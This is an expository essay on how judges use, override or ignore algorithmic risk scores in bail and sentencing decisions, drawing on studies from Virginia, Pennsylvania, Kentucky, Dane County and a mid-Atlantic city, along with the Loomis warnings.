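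In a survey of Virginia judges, a strong majority thought sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending, but they were much more divided about the state's risk tool. Some regarded it as an aid to their own judgment, while one likened it to going to psychics and paid its worksheets very little attention.

A strong majority also reported that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge may trust a low score but still choose jail because there is no treatment programme nearby, and the court record will show an override. In a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) doubt that this explains all the overrides, because judges also diverted few low-risk offenders in many of Virginia's most populous counties. The strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of these offenders, and the most lenient diverted almost 70 percent.

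### A Pennsylvania tool that judges ignored

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool that adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and type of offence, to a maximum of 18. Judges don't see the total. A small box on the sentencing form contains the words "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to order a presentence report, usually from the probation department, which might show that the defendant is suitable for an alternative to prison.

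For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties about the tool. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One didn't believe the county had such a tool, and called a supervising judge during the interview to check.

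Most of the judges found the advice of little use, whatever they thought of the prediction behind it. Some already ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious cases, and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contain only what a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

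The "Additional Information" message is also poor evidence about risk, because it appears for both the safest and the most dangerous defendants. Suppose the tool rates 10 percent of people who reoffend as low risk and 30 percent as high risk, and rates 30 percent of people who don't reoffend as low risk and 10 percent as high risk. The message then appears for 40 percent of each group, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the judge's estimate of the risk. An earlier version of the tool showed judges the score itself. The state's sentencing commission removed the score after years of public testimony from critics who feared that the tool would worsen racial bias.

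Distrust played a smaller part. About half of the judges worried that a formula would leave out a defendant's humanity, and some mentioned racial bias or thought that experienced judges did better without a tool. But they usually raised these doubts late in the interview, after Pruss had asked about other concerns. A narrow majority supported using risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Of the four who strongly advocated other risk tools, only one regularly consulted this one.

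Pruss concludes that the judges' behaviour had more to do with local habits, the removal of the score and poor training than with a lack of confidence in algorithms. That explanation fits this tool well, but the tool shows judges so little that we can't infer from their response how they would treat an actual score. Only 17 percent of the 86 judges she approached took part. Those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most judges, so their neglect of this one is stronger evidence that judges in general ignored it. The sentencing commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

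Judges' self-confidence matters too, since they have to compare a tool with their own judgment. Nine of the 15 volunteered that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to themselves. Seven said their sentencing was better than other judges'. A common view was that the tool might help someone younger and less experienced. A judge who believes this can think well of a tool and still see no reason to use it.

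### Public defenders and a sentence predictor

Greater accuracy alone doesn't solve this problem. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But the lawyers used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentencing.

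Abrams and colleagues identify several obstacles to lawyers' use of the software, drawing on interviews, a prediction quiz and the field results. The lawyers were reluctant to change their routines and doubted that the software would help enough to be worth it. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had, even though it predicted better than they did. Difficult ethical choices in its design also reduced trust.

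The complaint about missing information is partly sound. Suppose a lawyer's predictions are off by 10 months on average and the software's by 8. In one case out of ten, the lawyer knows that the victim will ask the judge for mercy, information that the software doesn't use. That gives her a good reason to predict a shorter sentence than the software does in that case, but no reason to ignore the software in the other nine, where she has nothing comparable to add. The caseworkers in Douglas County were also right that their tool left out the latest allegation, but an omission alone doesn't show how much weight a score deserves.

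The experiment's results may not apply to judges using risk scores, because it tested predicted sentences on defence lawyers, who don't decide what happens to the client. Judges might use a tool more, or less, when the decision is theirs. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about surveys like the one in Virginia, since people who say they welcome a tool may not use it when they have a case in front of them.

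### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky's 2011 law made the tool harder for judges to overlook, because officers had to report the risk level and judges had to give a reason for an override. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson published the first study of the law's effects in 2018. Accounts of her results can easily confuse the rate of release without money bail with the overall release rate, which also includes defendants who pay money bail and go home.

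According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that release without money bail rose 13 points in the months after the law took effect. The rise was larger among defendants at low or moderate risk. The overall release rate changed much less. Stevenson and Doleac report that it rose from 63 to 67 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have risen to 100 percent.

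These figures are compatible because many defendants can pay money bail. Albright estimates that the law raised release without money bail by 15 points among low and moderate-risk defendants. Overall release rose by only 4 points, so about 11 of every 15 people who newly avoided money bail would have paid it and left jail anyway. This calculation is rough because the two studies didn't use exactly the same cases. Judges may also have set higher bail for the defendants who still had to pay, which would have kept more of them in jail. Avoiding money bail still helps people who would otherwise have had to find the money, but it does little to reduce the number of people in jail.

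Neither gain lasted. Within a couple of years, the overall release rate had fallen below its pre-law level. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial rise in release without money bail had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Old habits may not fully explain the decline, because Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, while the decline was under way.

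Some judges released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. The median judge released 37 percent this way, overriding the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

Later papers sometimes describe the racial results in Kentucky too simply. Pruss, for instance, says research there showed that judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. Most of that gap, however, came from differences between judges.

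Stevenson and Doleac think that judges' careers help explain why they followed the recommendation so seldom. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Most state judges have to win elections or persuade politicians to reappoint them, and research on sentencing has found that judges become harsher as re-election approaches. In Kentucky voters choose the judges, and in Virginia the legislature does. New Jersey, where the governor appoints them, also adopted a risk tool, and its jail population fell steeply. Two successive governors supported the reform. But the tool was part of a much broader bail law, so the comparison can't show how much the method of appointment mattered.

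### How a recommendation can move the blame

If fear of blame makes judges strict, a recommendation to be lenient might protect them. Albright builds this idea into her comparison of expected costs, in which a judge sets money bail when

*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*.

The left side is the chance of misconduct times the judge's loss from it, and the right side is the chance of detention times the loss from detention.

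In her version, judges risk only their reputations, and they have less to lose if they set money bail. A judge who asks for no money looks foolish if the defendant is arrested again. If the judge asks for money and the defendant pays, gets out and is arrested, the public thinks the judge was right to be strict. If the defendant stays in jail, the judge faces some criticism for the detention but no visible mistake, because nobody can find out whether release would have been safe.

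A recommendation could change *p* in this model by giving the judge information about the defendant's risk. It could also lower *M*. If a judge follows the legislature's recommendation and the defendant reoffends, the judge can blame the legislature, so the same mistake hurts the judge less.

Judge Allen set money bail for Daniel Hale because 0.6*D* was more than 0.5*D*. Suppose the new recommendation makes a mistake a quarter less bad for him, so that *M* falls from 2*D* to 1.5*D*. The 0.6*D* then becomes 0.45*D*, which is less than 0.5*D*, so Allen releases Hale without money bail, even though he still thinks Hale has a 30 percent chance of getting into trouble.

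The recommendation has raised the highest risk Allen will accept from 25 to about 33 percent. It doesn't change his decision about a defendant he puts at 20 percent, whom he would have released anyway, or one he puts at 50 percent, whom he would still detain. It would also have no effect if Allen's *M* reflected only his moral views, because a judge who thinks a new crime is morally twice as bad as a needless detention won't change her mind when someone else will take the blame.

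Kentucky's experience can help test the two routes against each other. Judges there could already hear defendants' risk levels before June 2011, when the state introduced a recommendation that depended only on the level. If the recommendation affected judges only by revealing the level, their decisions shouldn't have changed. If it reduced the blame judges faced for a mistake, release without money bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones, who had no recommendation.

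### What changed in Kentucky's bail decisions

Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 cases. She first compared the change in release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31 percent. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

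The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60 percent for defendants with no points, and by 10.1 percentage points from 18 percent for those with 13 points. The relative increase was therefore much greater near the top of the moderate range, where judges had been strictest.

Her other comparison concerns defendants on either side of a cut-off. The table gives the gaps in release without money bail that she found, in percentage points:

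| Cut-off | What changes there | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | Risk level only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high | Risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

The 6.2 percentage points in the bottom row are her first estimate of how much the recommendation increased release without money bail for defendants near the upper cut-off. After the law, defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail 16 percent of the time, so this is a relative increase of about 40 percent. About 60 percent of people just above the cut-off had a felony conviction, compared with about 40 percent of people just below it. That could explain part of the gap in release rates in either period, but the difference was the same before and after the law, so it should cancel out of the change.

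Some of the 6.2 points may come from judges who started using the risk level only when the law required it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. This estimate comes from the top row, where the gap before the law was about 80 percent of its later size (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

If the other 20 percent of cases gained a risk level as well as a recommendation, then

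recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of the "high" level.

The effect of the "high" level was at most about 8.1 points, because levels were used in 80 percent of cases and an effect of that size would by itself produce the whole 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. The formula gives 4.6 points for an effect of 8.1 and 6.2 points for an effect of zero. Dividing these results by 16 percent gives the bounds of roughly 30 and 40 percent.

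The bounds are less certain than they look because they treat the 80 percent figure as exact. That figure is a ratio of two estimates, and the earlier estimate is based on less than three months of data. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases before the law, the "high" level could have had an effect of up to 13 points. The lower bound for the recommendation would then be about zero.

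Albright also checked obviously low-risk defendants, who made up about 7 percent of all cases. Judges should have learned almost nothing new about these defendants from hearing the risk level, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

### Whether blame is the reason

These results make it hard to believe that recommendations affect decisions only because judges learn the risk level from them. They are weaker evidence that recommendations change how much blame judges expect for mistakes, because Albright did not measure expected blame. She describes her results as consistent with that explanation.

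Other explanations also fit. Kentucky's recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the law now favoured release. Others may have followed it to avoid the small effort of giving a reason. The law may also have changed what judges believed about risk. They had never heard what probability "moderate" or "low" stood for, and a judge who had taken "moderate" to mean dangerous could reasonably infer from the new law that it didn't. Judges may also have changed their beliefs about the obviously low-risk group. Before the law, they required money from a third of these defendants, and some may have overestimated how often such people get into trouble.

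Judges' public statements partly support the blame explanation. Albright cites reporting from New York City that judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a finding by Angelova and colleagues that bail judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest provided no information about the next person before the judge, but it may have made a mistake seem worse. It may also have frightened the judge into overestimating the danger, which would raise *p* instead of *M*.

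A study could separate these explanations by varying who can see the recommendation. The judge gets the same information either way, but the recommendation offers much less protection as a defence if the public doesn't know about it. If the recommendation had a larger effect when it was public, the difference would be hard to explain by what the judge learned about risk.

The protection may also have limits. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't explain why release without money bail declined again in later years. Perhaps judges found that critics blamed them anyway when a release went wrong, but nobody has shown this.

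### Recommendations to be strict

A recommendation can also discourage leniency, because judges who release someone against advice have to defend both the release and their departure from the advice. In the model, *M* rises above its usual level, and the judge sets money bail for people she would have released if she had received no recommendation.

Albright gives an example from Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for his removal in 2021 after a man killed people while free on low bail. Critics pointed out that the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. She also quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after a program had rated them high risk. Both are anecdotes, and the Milwaukee criticism might have been just as fierce without the assessment.

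Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess's 2022 theoretical model allows a recommendation to change people's preferences as well as their beliefs. As Albright explains, this can be useful when a tool's designer and its users disagree about how bad each mistake is. Kentucky's legislature wanted more people released than its judges did. By making a failed release less damaging to the judge, a recommendation could bring judges' decisions closer to what the legislature wanted. That is an improvement only if the legislature had a better view than the judges of how bad each mistake is. A legislature that wanted more people in jail could use the same method.

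The nearest comparison outside the courts is David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains people facing deportation. Albright reports that Hausman found the agency's release rate fell by 50 percent after its risk tool stopped recommending release. This large drop is consistent with the blame explanation, but the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, and Hausman's data can't separate the effects of the two changes. Immigration officers also work for the agency that sets the recommendations, so they may have read the change as an instruction from their employer. Judges don't take orders from the designers of a risk tool.

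### Scores as reasons for a decision already made

Officials who can use a score to deflect blame may mention it most when it suits them. The judges interviewed for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, for example, cited scores to justify punitive decisions. They may have decided first and looked for a reason afterwards.

Selective citation alone doesn't show that a judge made up her mind before seeing the scores. Suppose Judge Hart detains two defendants. She cites the first defendant's high score but doesn't mention the low score of the second, who has threatened a witness. She may have decided both cases before she saw the scores. Or she may have been undecided about the first defendant until the high score persuaded her, and considered the second's low score but given the threat more weight. In either case, an observer in the courtroom would hear her mention only the score that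 agreed with her decision.

Interviews can reveal more than the court record, because judges sometimes admit to using a score to protect themselves from blame. But they are describing their reasoning after the fact, which people don't always do accurately. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study, for example, overestimated how often they had changed their answers. Judges who like to think of themselves as independent have another reason to misdescribe their reasoning. One judge told Pruss at the start of the interview that voters had chosen "a judge, not a robot".

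To find out whether the decision came first, researchers need to know what the judge would have done without the score. Suppose a court withholds scores at random, and Hart detains 60 out of 100 high-scoring defendants when she doesn't see their scores. If she also detains 60 out of 100 similar defendants when she does see them, and cites the score in 50 of those cases, she is probably using the scores mostly to justify decisions she would have made without them. If she detains 75, the scores have increased detention by 15 in every 100 cases. Researchers can't tell which 15 from her stated reasons, because she may cite the score just as readily for people she would have detained anyway.

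Even then, it isn't always clear whether a score caused a decision or merely excused it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score could give political cover to judges who already want to be lenient. For example, a judge might want to release a defendant but fear the headlines. If the tool recommends release, she might follow the recommendation and say so in court. An observer could fairly call the recommendation an excuse, since she already wanted to release the defendant, but she would not have done so without it.

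## Whether overriding the score improves decisions

A judge who overrides a score may know something that the tool leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, which economists call private information. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County seem to have used such information when they disregarded scores that a software fault had distorted. But a judge may also override a score because of a stereotype, a hunch or a frightening recent case, and the court file rarely shows which. Researchers therefore look at what defendants did afterward. If judges' private information is useful, their overrides should lead to fewer arrests and missed court dates than following the score would have.

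### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

A judge who jails more people will usually see fewer arrests, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate. Suppose Judge Irving releases 80 out of 100 defendants. They would compare her with a court that releases the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. Seventy people would be released either way, and 10 of them go on to miss court or be arrested. Irving also releases 10 people with higher scores and jails 10 with lower scores whom the court would have released.

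If 4 of the 10 high scorers get into trouble, and only 1 of the 10 low scorers would have, Irving's misconduct rate is 14 out of 80 and the tool's is 11 out of 80. Her overrides have led to three more incidents without reducing the number of people in jail. If instead 1 of the high scorers got into trouble and 4 of the low scorers would have, her overrides would have prevented three incidents. With enough cases, that would be good evidence that she knew something not included in the score.

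Irving jailed the 10 low scorers, so nobody can observe how many of them would have got into trouble if released. Angelova and colleagues estimate this from other judges who received similar defendants. They take everyone with a score at or below a certain cut-off, then compare each judge's release rate for this group with the misconduct rate among those the judge released. For example, judges who release 80 percent of the group might see a misconduct rate of 12 percent, and judges who release 90 percent might see 13 percent. Extending a straight line through these points to a release rate of 100 percent gives 14 percent, the estimated misconduct rate if a court released the whole group.

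This estimate assumes that judges working at similar times received similar defendants, and that the line stays straight until it reaches 100 percent. Unlike simpler comparisons of strict and lenient judges, it doesn't assume that judges agree about who is dangerous. The line usually doesn't have to extend far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Still, the conclusions depend heavily on extending it. If the researchers had instead allowed for all the detained defendants behaving well, or all behaving badly, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

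### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the city's 62 bail judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only if they are relevant to the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The report also included facts that the tool didn't use, such as the defendant's race and address and a detailed description of the charges. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The researchers had the reports too, so they could see most of what the judges knew.

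The tool recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges released 54 percent of these defendants and detained 12 percent of those whom the tool recommended for release. Overall, 83 percent of defendants got out before trial, and 15.9 percent of those who got out missed court or were arrested again.

In a 2025 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool at the same release rate and 10 percent did better. On average, judges' departures from the tool's ranking raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

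The 90 percent is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge who does worse than the tool overall may still have made many good overrides. With the margin of error, the share could be anywhere from roughly 78 to 100 percent. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing the same number of defendants at random, but this estimate is less precise, with a range of about 41 to 97 percent.

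Taken literally, the random benchmark implies that judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. If the city had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7 percent, which is lower than the rate among the people judges chose to release. Out of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, and about 13 of them committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have raised that number to about 15, so the 17 people in jail would have added only one or two. But given the margin of error on the 14.7 percent, the misconduct rate among the people in jail could have been anywhere from zero to about 20 percent. At the top of that range, judges were detaining somewhat riskier people, as they intended.

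Judges who did well compared with the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so luck doesn't explain all the differences between judges.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation didn't detectably predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. In New York, Oren and Topaz found that judges with a law enforcement background detained more people. Greater severity can't by itself explain the 25-point gap, because the method compares each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate.

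Angelova and colleagues tested whether the better judges had made better use of the facts in the score by building a model that predicted judges' decisions from those facts alone. If the judges had followed the model's predictions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges actually did better than the model of their own decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. The researchers conclude that the two groups differed in how they used private information.

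This argument is partly circular. The researchers had sorted the judges by performance, so if the facts in the score don't explain the difference between the groups, something outside the score must. The pretrial reports offer more direct evidence. Weaker judges were much less likely than better ones to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. Weaker judges were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. In a survey about money bail, weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while better judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

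The better judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points less often for defendants with the same score. They more often ordered drug and alcohol conditions, supervision, or no contact with the victim. If these conditions kept people out of trouble, some of the better judges' advantage came from how they managed released defendants rather than from knowing whom to release.

The better and weaker judges also seem to have reacted differently after police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was on pretrial release. Across all judges, release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, and were back to normal by the fourth. They fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and rose by a negligible 0.2 points among the better ones. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is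 suggestive evidence that better judges are less easily alarmed.

### The Dane County trial

The comparison at equal release rates doesn't show whether judges would do better without a score. The Dane County trial tested this by giving the judge the PSA printout only in even-numbered cases. In the first year of data, Imai and colleagues found that the judge released people on a signed promise in 705 of the 948 cases with the printout and 705 of the 943 without it.

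Although the totals were equal, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases without the printout and 75 percent with it, so the judge was stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. The printout may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. In their interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020), Greiner, Halen and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied less from case to case when the judge had the printout.

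*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 58 percent avoided cash bail in cases without the printout and 45 percent in cases with it. Most of the additional bail was $500 or less. The changes in bail had no detectable effect on new arrests, which followed in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it. There was also no clear difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

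Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. First, the PSA did not distinguish risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County, where defendants rated as likely to miss court did so only modestly more often than those with low scores. Second, cash bail may have changed few defendants' behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would have got into trouble without cash bail but stayed out of trouble with it. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have done little good.

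A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, seven months before the interim report.

### The judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone

The trial's overall results don't show whether the individual decisions that changed were better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) developed a method to find out. They judge each decision by what the defendant would do if released without cash bail. One kind of error is to release someone whom police then arrest. The other, needless bail, is to require cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested if released without it.

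The table shows 200 invented cases from a trial like Dane County's. The court calculates a recommendation in every case but shows it to the judge in only half. Nobody knows what defendants who received cash bail would have done without it.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | 100 cases without the score | 100 cases with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 10 arrested, 45 not | 11 arrested, 47 not |
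| Release | Cash bail | 10 (unknown) | 7 (unknown) |
| Cash bail | Release | 6 arrested, 14 not | 4 arrested, 11 not |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15 (unknown) | 20 (unknown) |

The first step is to compare the judge's decisions with and without the score. Police arrest 16 of the people the judge releases without the score and 15 of those released with it, so the score has prevented one error of the first kind. Needless bail is harder to count because nobody knows how many people in each group would stay out of trouble if released. But the court assigned cases at random, so that number should be the same in both groups. The judge releases 59 of these people without the score and 58 with it, so the score must have led to one more case of needless cash bail. The total number of errors is therefore the same.

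The second step is to compare the judge alone with the score alone. No court in the trial followed the recommendations automatically, but researchers can work out part of what would have happened if one had. Only cases where the judge and the score disagreed affect the comparison. In 20 cases, the judge without the score released someone despite a recommendation of cash bail. Following the recommendation would have prevented 6 arrests of released defendants and added 14 cases of needless bail, a net increase of 8 errors. In 10 other cases, the judge set cash bail despite a recommendation of release. Following the recommendation in those cases would have added 10 errors if all the defendants would have been arrested after release, and removed 10 if none would have been. The score alone would therefore have made between 2 fewer and 18 more errors than the judge.

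The cases with the score narrow this range. In both groups, the tool recommends release for 65 people. With the score, the judge releases 58 of them, of whom 11 are arrested and 47 are not. The 65 people in the other group should be similar, so at least 11 of them would be arrested if released and at least 47 would not. Since 10 arrests and 45 people without arrests are already known there, between 1 and 8 of the 10 unknown defendants would have been arrested. The score alone would therefore have made between 0 and 14 more errors than the judge, including between 5 and 12 more cases of needless bail. (A real analysis also has to allow for chance differences between the groups.)

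In the Dane County data, showing the judge the PSA made no detectable difference to the number of errors when new arrests were the outcome. Following the PSA alone would have led to clearly more needless bail than the judge's decisions did, and it is unclear whether it would have prevented more arrests. The judge's decisions were better than the PSA's if needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, the results don't clearly favour either. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested recommendations from Llama 3, a now outdated language model, and found that following them would also have led to more needless bail.

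These comparisons assume that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision. Danser and colleagues report that prosecutors and defence lawyers could also see the printout, and a defence lawyer might have changed a client's behaviour by warning them about a high score. The method also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested without it, including people who would be arrested even with it. If bail deters only 5 percent of defendants, many of these "correct" decisions do not prevent an arrest.

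### Why the results differ

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, whereas the judge in Dane County did at least as well as the PSA on most of these measures. This may be partly because the PSA's recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, in the cases without a printout, the framework recommended cash bail for 36.5 percent of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25.2 percent. A rule that requires bail from more people will usually require it from more harmless people, even if it ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does.

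Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by fixing the release rate. Their results show how well judges rank defendants, while the Dane County results show what would happen if a court adopted a particular set of recommendations. Dane County could have made its recommendations more lenient without changing the PSA's predictions. The two places also differed in other ways. The PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, and the judge there may have resembled the better judges in the other city.

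Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study compared an algorithm with bail judges who worked without one. According to Angelova and colleagues, it showed that algorithms can substantially outperform such judges. But even if an algorithm predicts better than an unaided judge, a judge who sees its scores might still improve on it by correcting its mistakes. Angelova and colleagues tested this with judges who had scores, and found that most made worse decisions by overriding the scores than they would have by following them. They also used Kleinberg and colleagues' method to build an algorithm that was more accurate than the city's simple points system, and estimated that 95 percent of judges did worse than this algorithm.

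The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test for systematic prediction mistakes and applied it to New York judges. The test checks whether any consistent preference could explain a judge's choices, without comparing the judge with a particular tool. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 30 percent of whom commit misconduct, and jails another group, at most 20 percent of whom would have. If she minds misconduct equally in both groups, no degree of strictness can explain both choices, so she must have misjudged the risk. But if the first group is young and she is deliberately lenient with young people, she may have judged the risk correctly. The test therefore requires an assumption about which characteristics affect a judge's preferences and an upper limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been.

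### Whether arrests and missed court dates measure good decisions

All of these studies evaluate decisions by what happened afterwards, usually whether defendants missed court or were arrested. Both measures are imperfect, because people sometimes miss court when a bus is late, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. Judges may also care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may accept more risk to treat racial groups more equally. A judge who seems worse than the tool may therefore be pursuing a different aim.

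Angelova and colleagues reply that bail judges in the city they studied may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. That is a good reason to hold judges to this standard, but it doesn't show that judges had no other aims. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests, and the results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

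They also checked whether the weaker judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. For about a third of judges, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct was smaller than the tool's. But judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to do better on this measure, so a trade-off is an unlikely explanation. To test for other aims, the researchers analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. If judges looked worse than the tool only because they were deliberately lenient with young people, for example, they shouldn't look worse when the comparison includes only young people. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

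These checks make it unlikely that different priorities among the recorded outcomes explain the main result. They are less able to rule out errors in the records. If police arrest some people more readily than others for the same behaviour, every measure based on arrests will reflect that. The analysis of missed court dates avoids this problem, but it can't show who committed crimes. The checks also don't account for differences in the harm that detention causes. Jailing a single parent may do more damage than jailing someone with no dependants, even if both pose the same risk.

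## Attempts to change how people use scores

### The Loomis warnings

The best-known attempt to stop judges from relying too heavily on a risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

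Loomis argued that the judge should not have considered his COMPAS score, partly because its formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use these scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

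In Wisconsin, every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings. Judges read that the company behind COMPAS keeps the formula secret, and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people. They also read that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody had yet checked it on the state's population, and that its purpose was to help the corrections department, not sentencing judges.

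These warnings are meant to reduce deference, but a judge can't work out how far to discount a score from a statement that some studies have raised questions. Suppose a "high" score normally triples the odds of reoffending but only doubles them for minority defendants. If Judge Cole puts a minority defendant's risk at 20 percent before seeing a high score, he should then raise it to 33 percent instead of 43.

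In Loomis's own case, a written warning did not stop the prosecutor from asking the judge to use the risk score in choosing the sentence. Loomis's report already stated that such scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to incarcerate someone. The judge mentioned the score when he ruled out probation, but later said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this.

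*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out a contradiction in the court's reasoning. The court praised risk assessments for their potential to improve sentencing, which they can do only if they change some sentences, but it upheld this sentence on the grounds that the score had not changed it.

### An experiment with the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution, a warning about the limitations of machine advice, in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans who had served on juries and showed them fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying which defendants went on to reoffend.

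A person's estimate of risk can change without changing their decision. Someone who refuses bail whenever they put the risk above 50 percent will still refuse it if their estimate falls from 70 to 60 percent after a warning.

The researchers tried several variations, none of which made much difference. They rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. They also dropped the step in which participants decided before seeing the prediction, in case people were defending their first answer. In another version, they included more defendants charged with violent crimes.

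Feedback combined with payment for correct answers had a small effect, which became clearer when the researchers added strong graphical warnings. Participants then followed the advice less often, but mainly when it was closer to the truth. Even a uniform loss of trust would be harmful. If a tool is right in 68 cases out of 100, people who disregard a quarter of its predictions at random will disregard 17 correct ones and 8 wrong ones.

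Judges may respond differently, since they have more experience and have to defend their decisions. But Skitka's students knew that their flight aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A warning about a specific case might work better than a general one. For example, a judge could read that the PSA doesn't separately estimate the danger to the partner of someone charged with domestic violence. That would give her a reason to discount the score in that case but not in others.

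Another option is to withhold advice when it is unlikely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes a system that tries to do this. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than when they always received advice. But a judge might infer something from a missing score, as Virginia's judges seem to have done when the tool made no recommendation.

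### Recording a judgment before seeing the score

A court could require judges to write down their own estimate before they open the score. This is meant to prevent automation bias, because a judge who has already thought about the case can't use the score to avoid thinking about it. But she may then defend her first view and accept the score only when it agrees with it.

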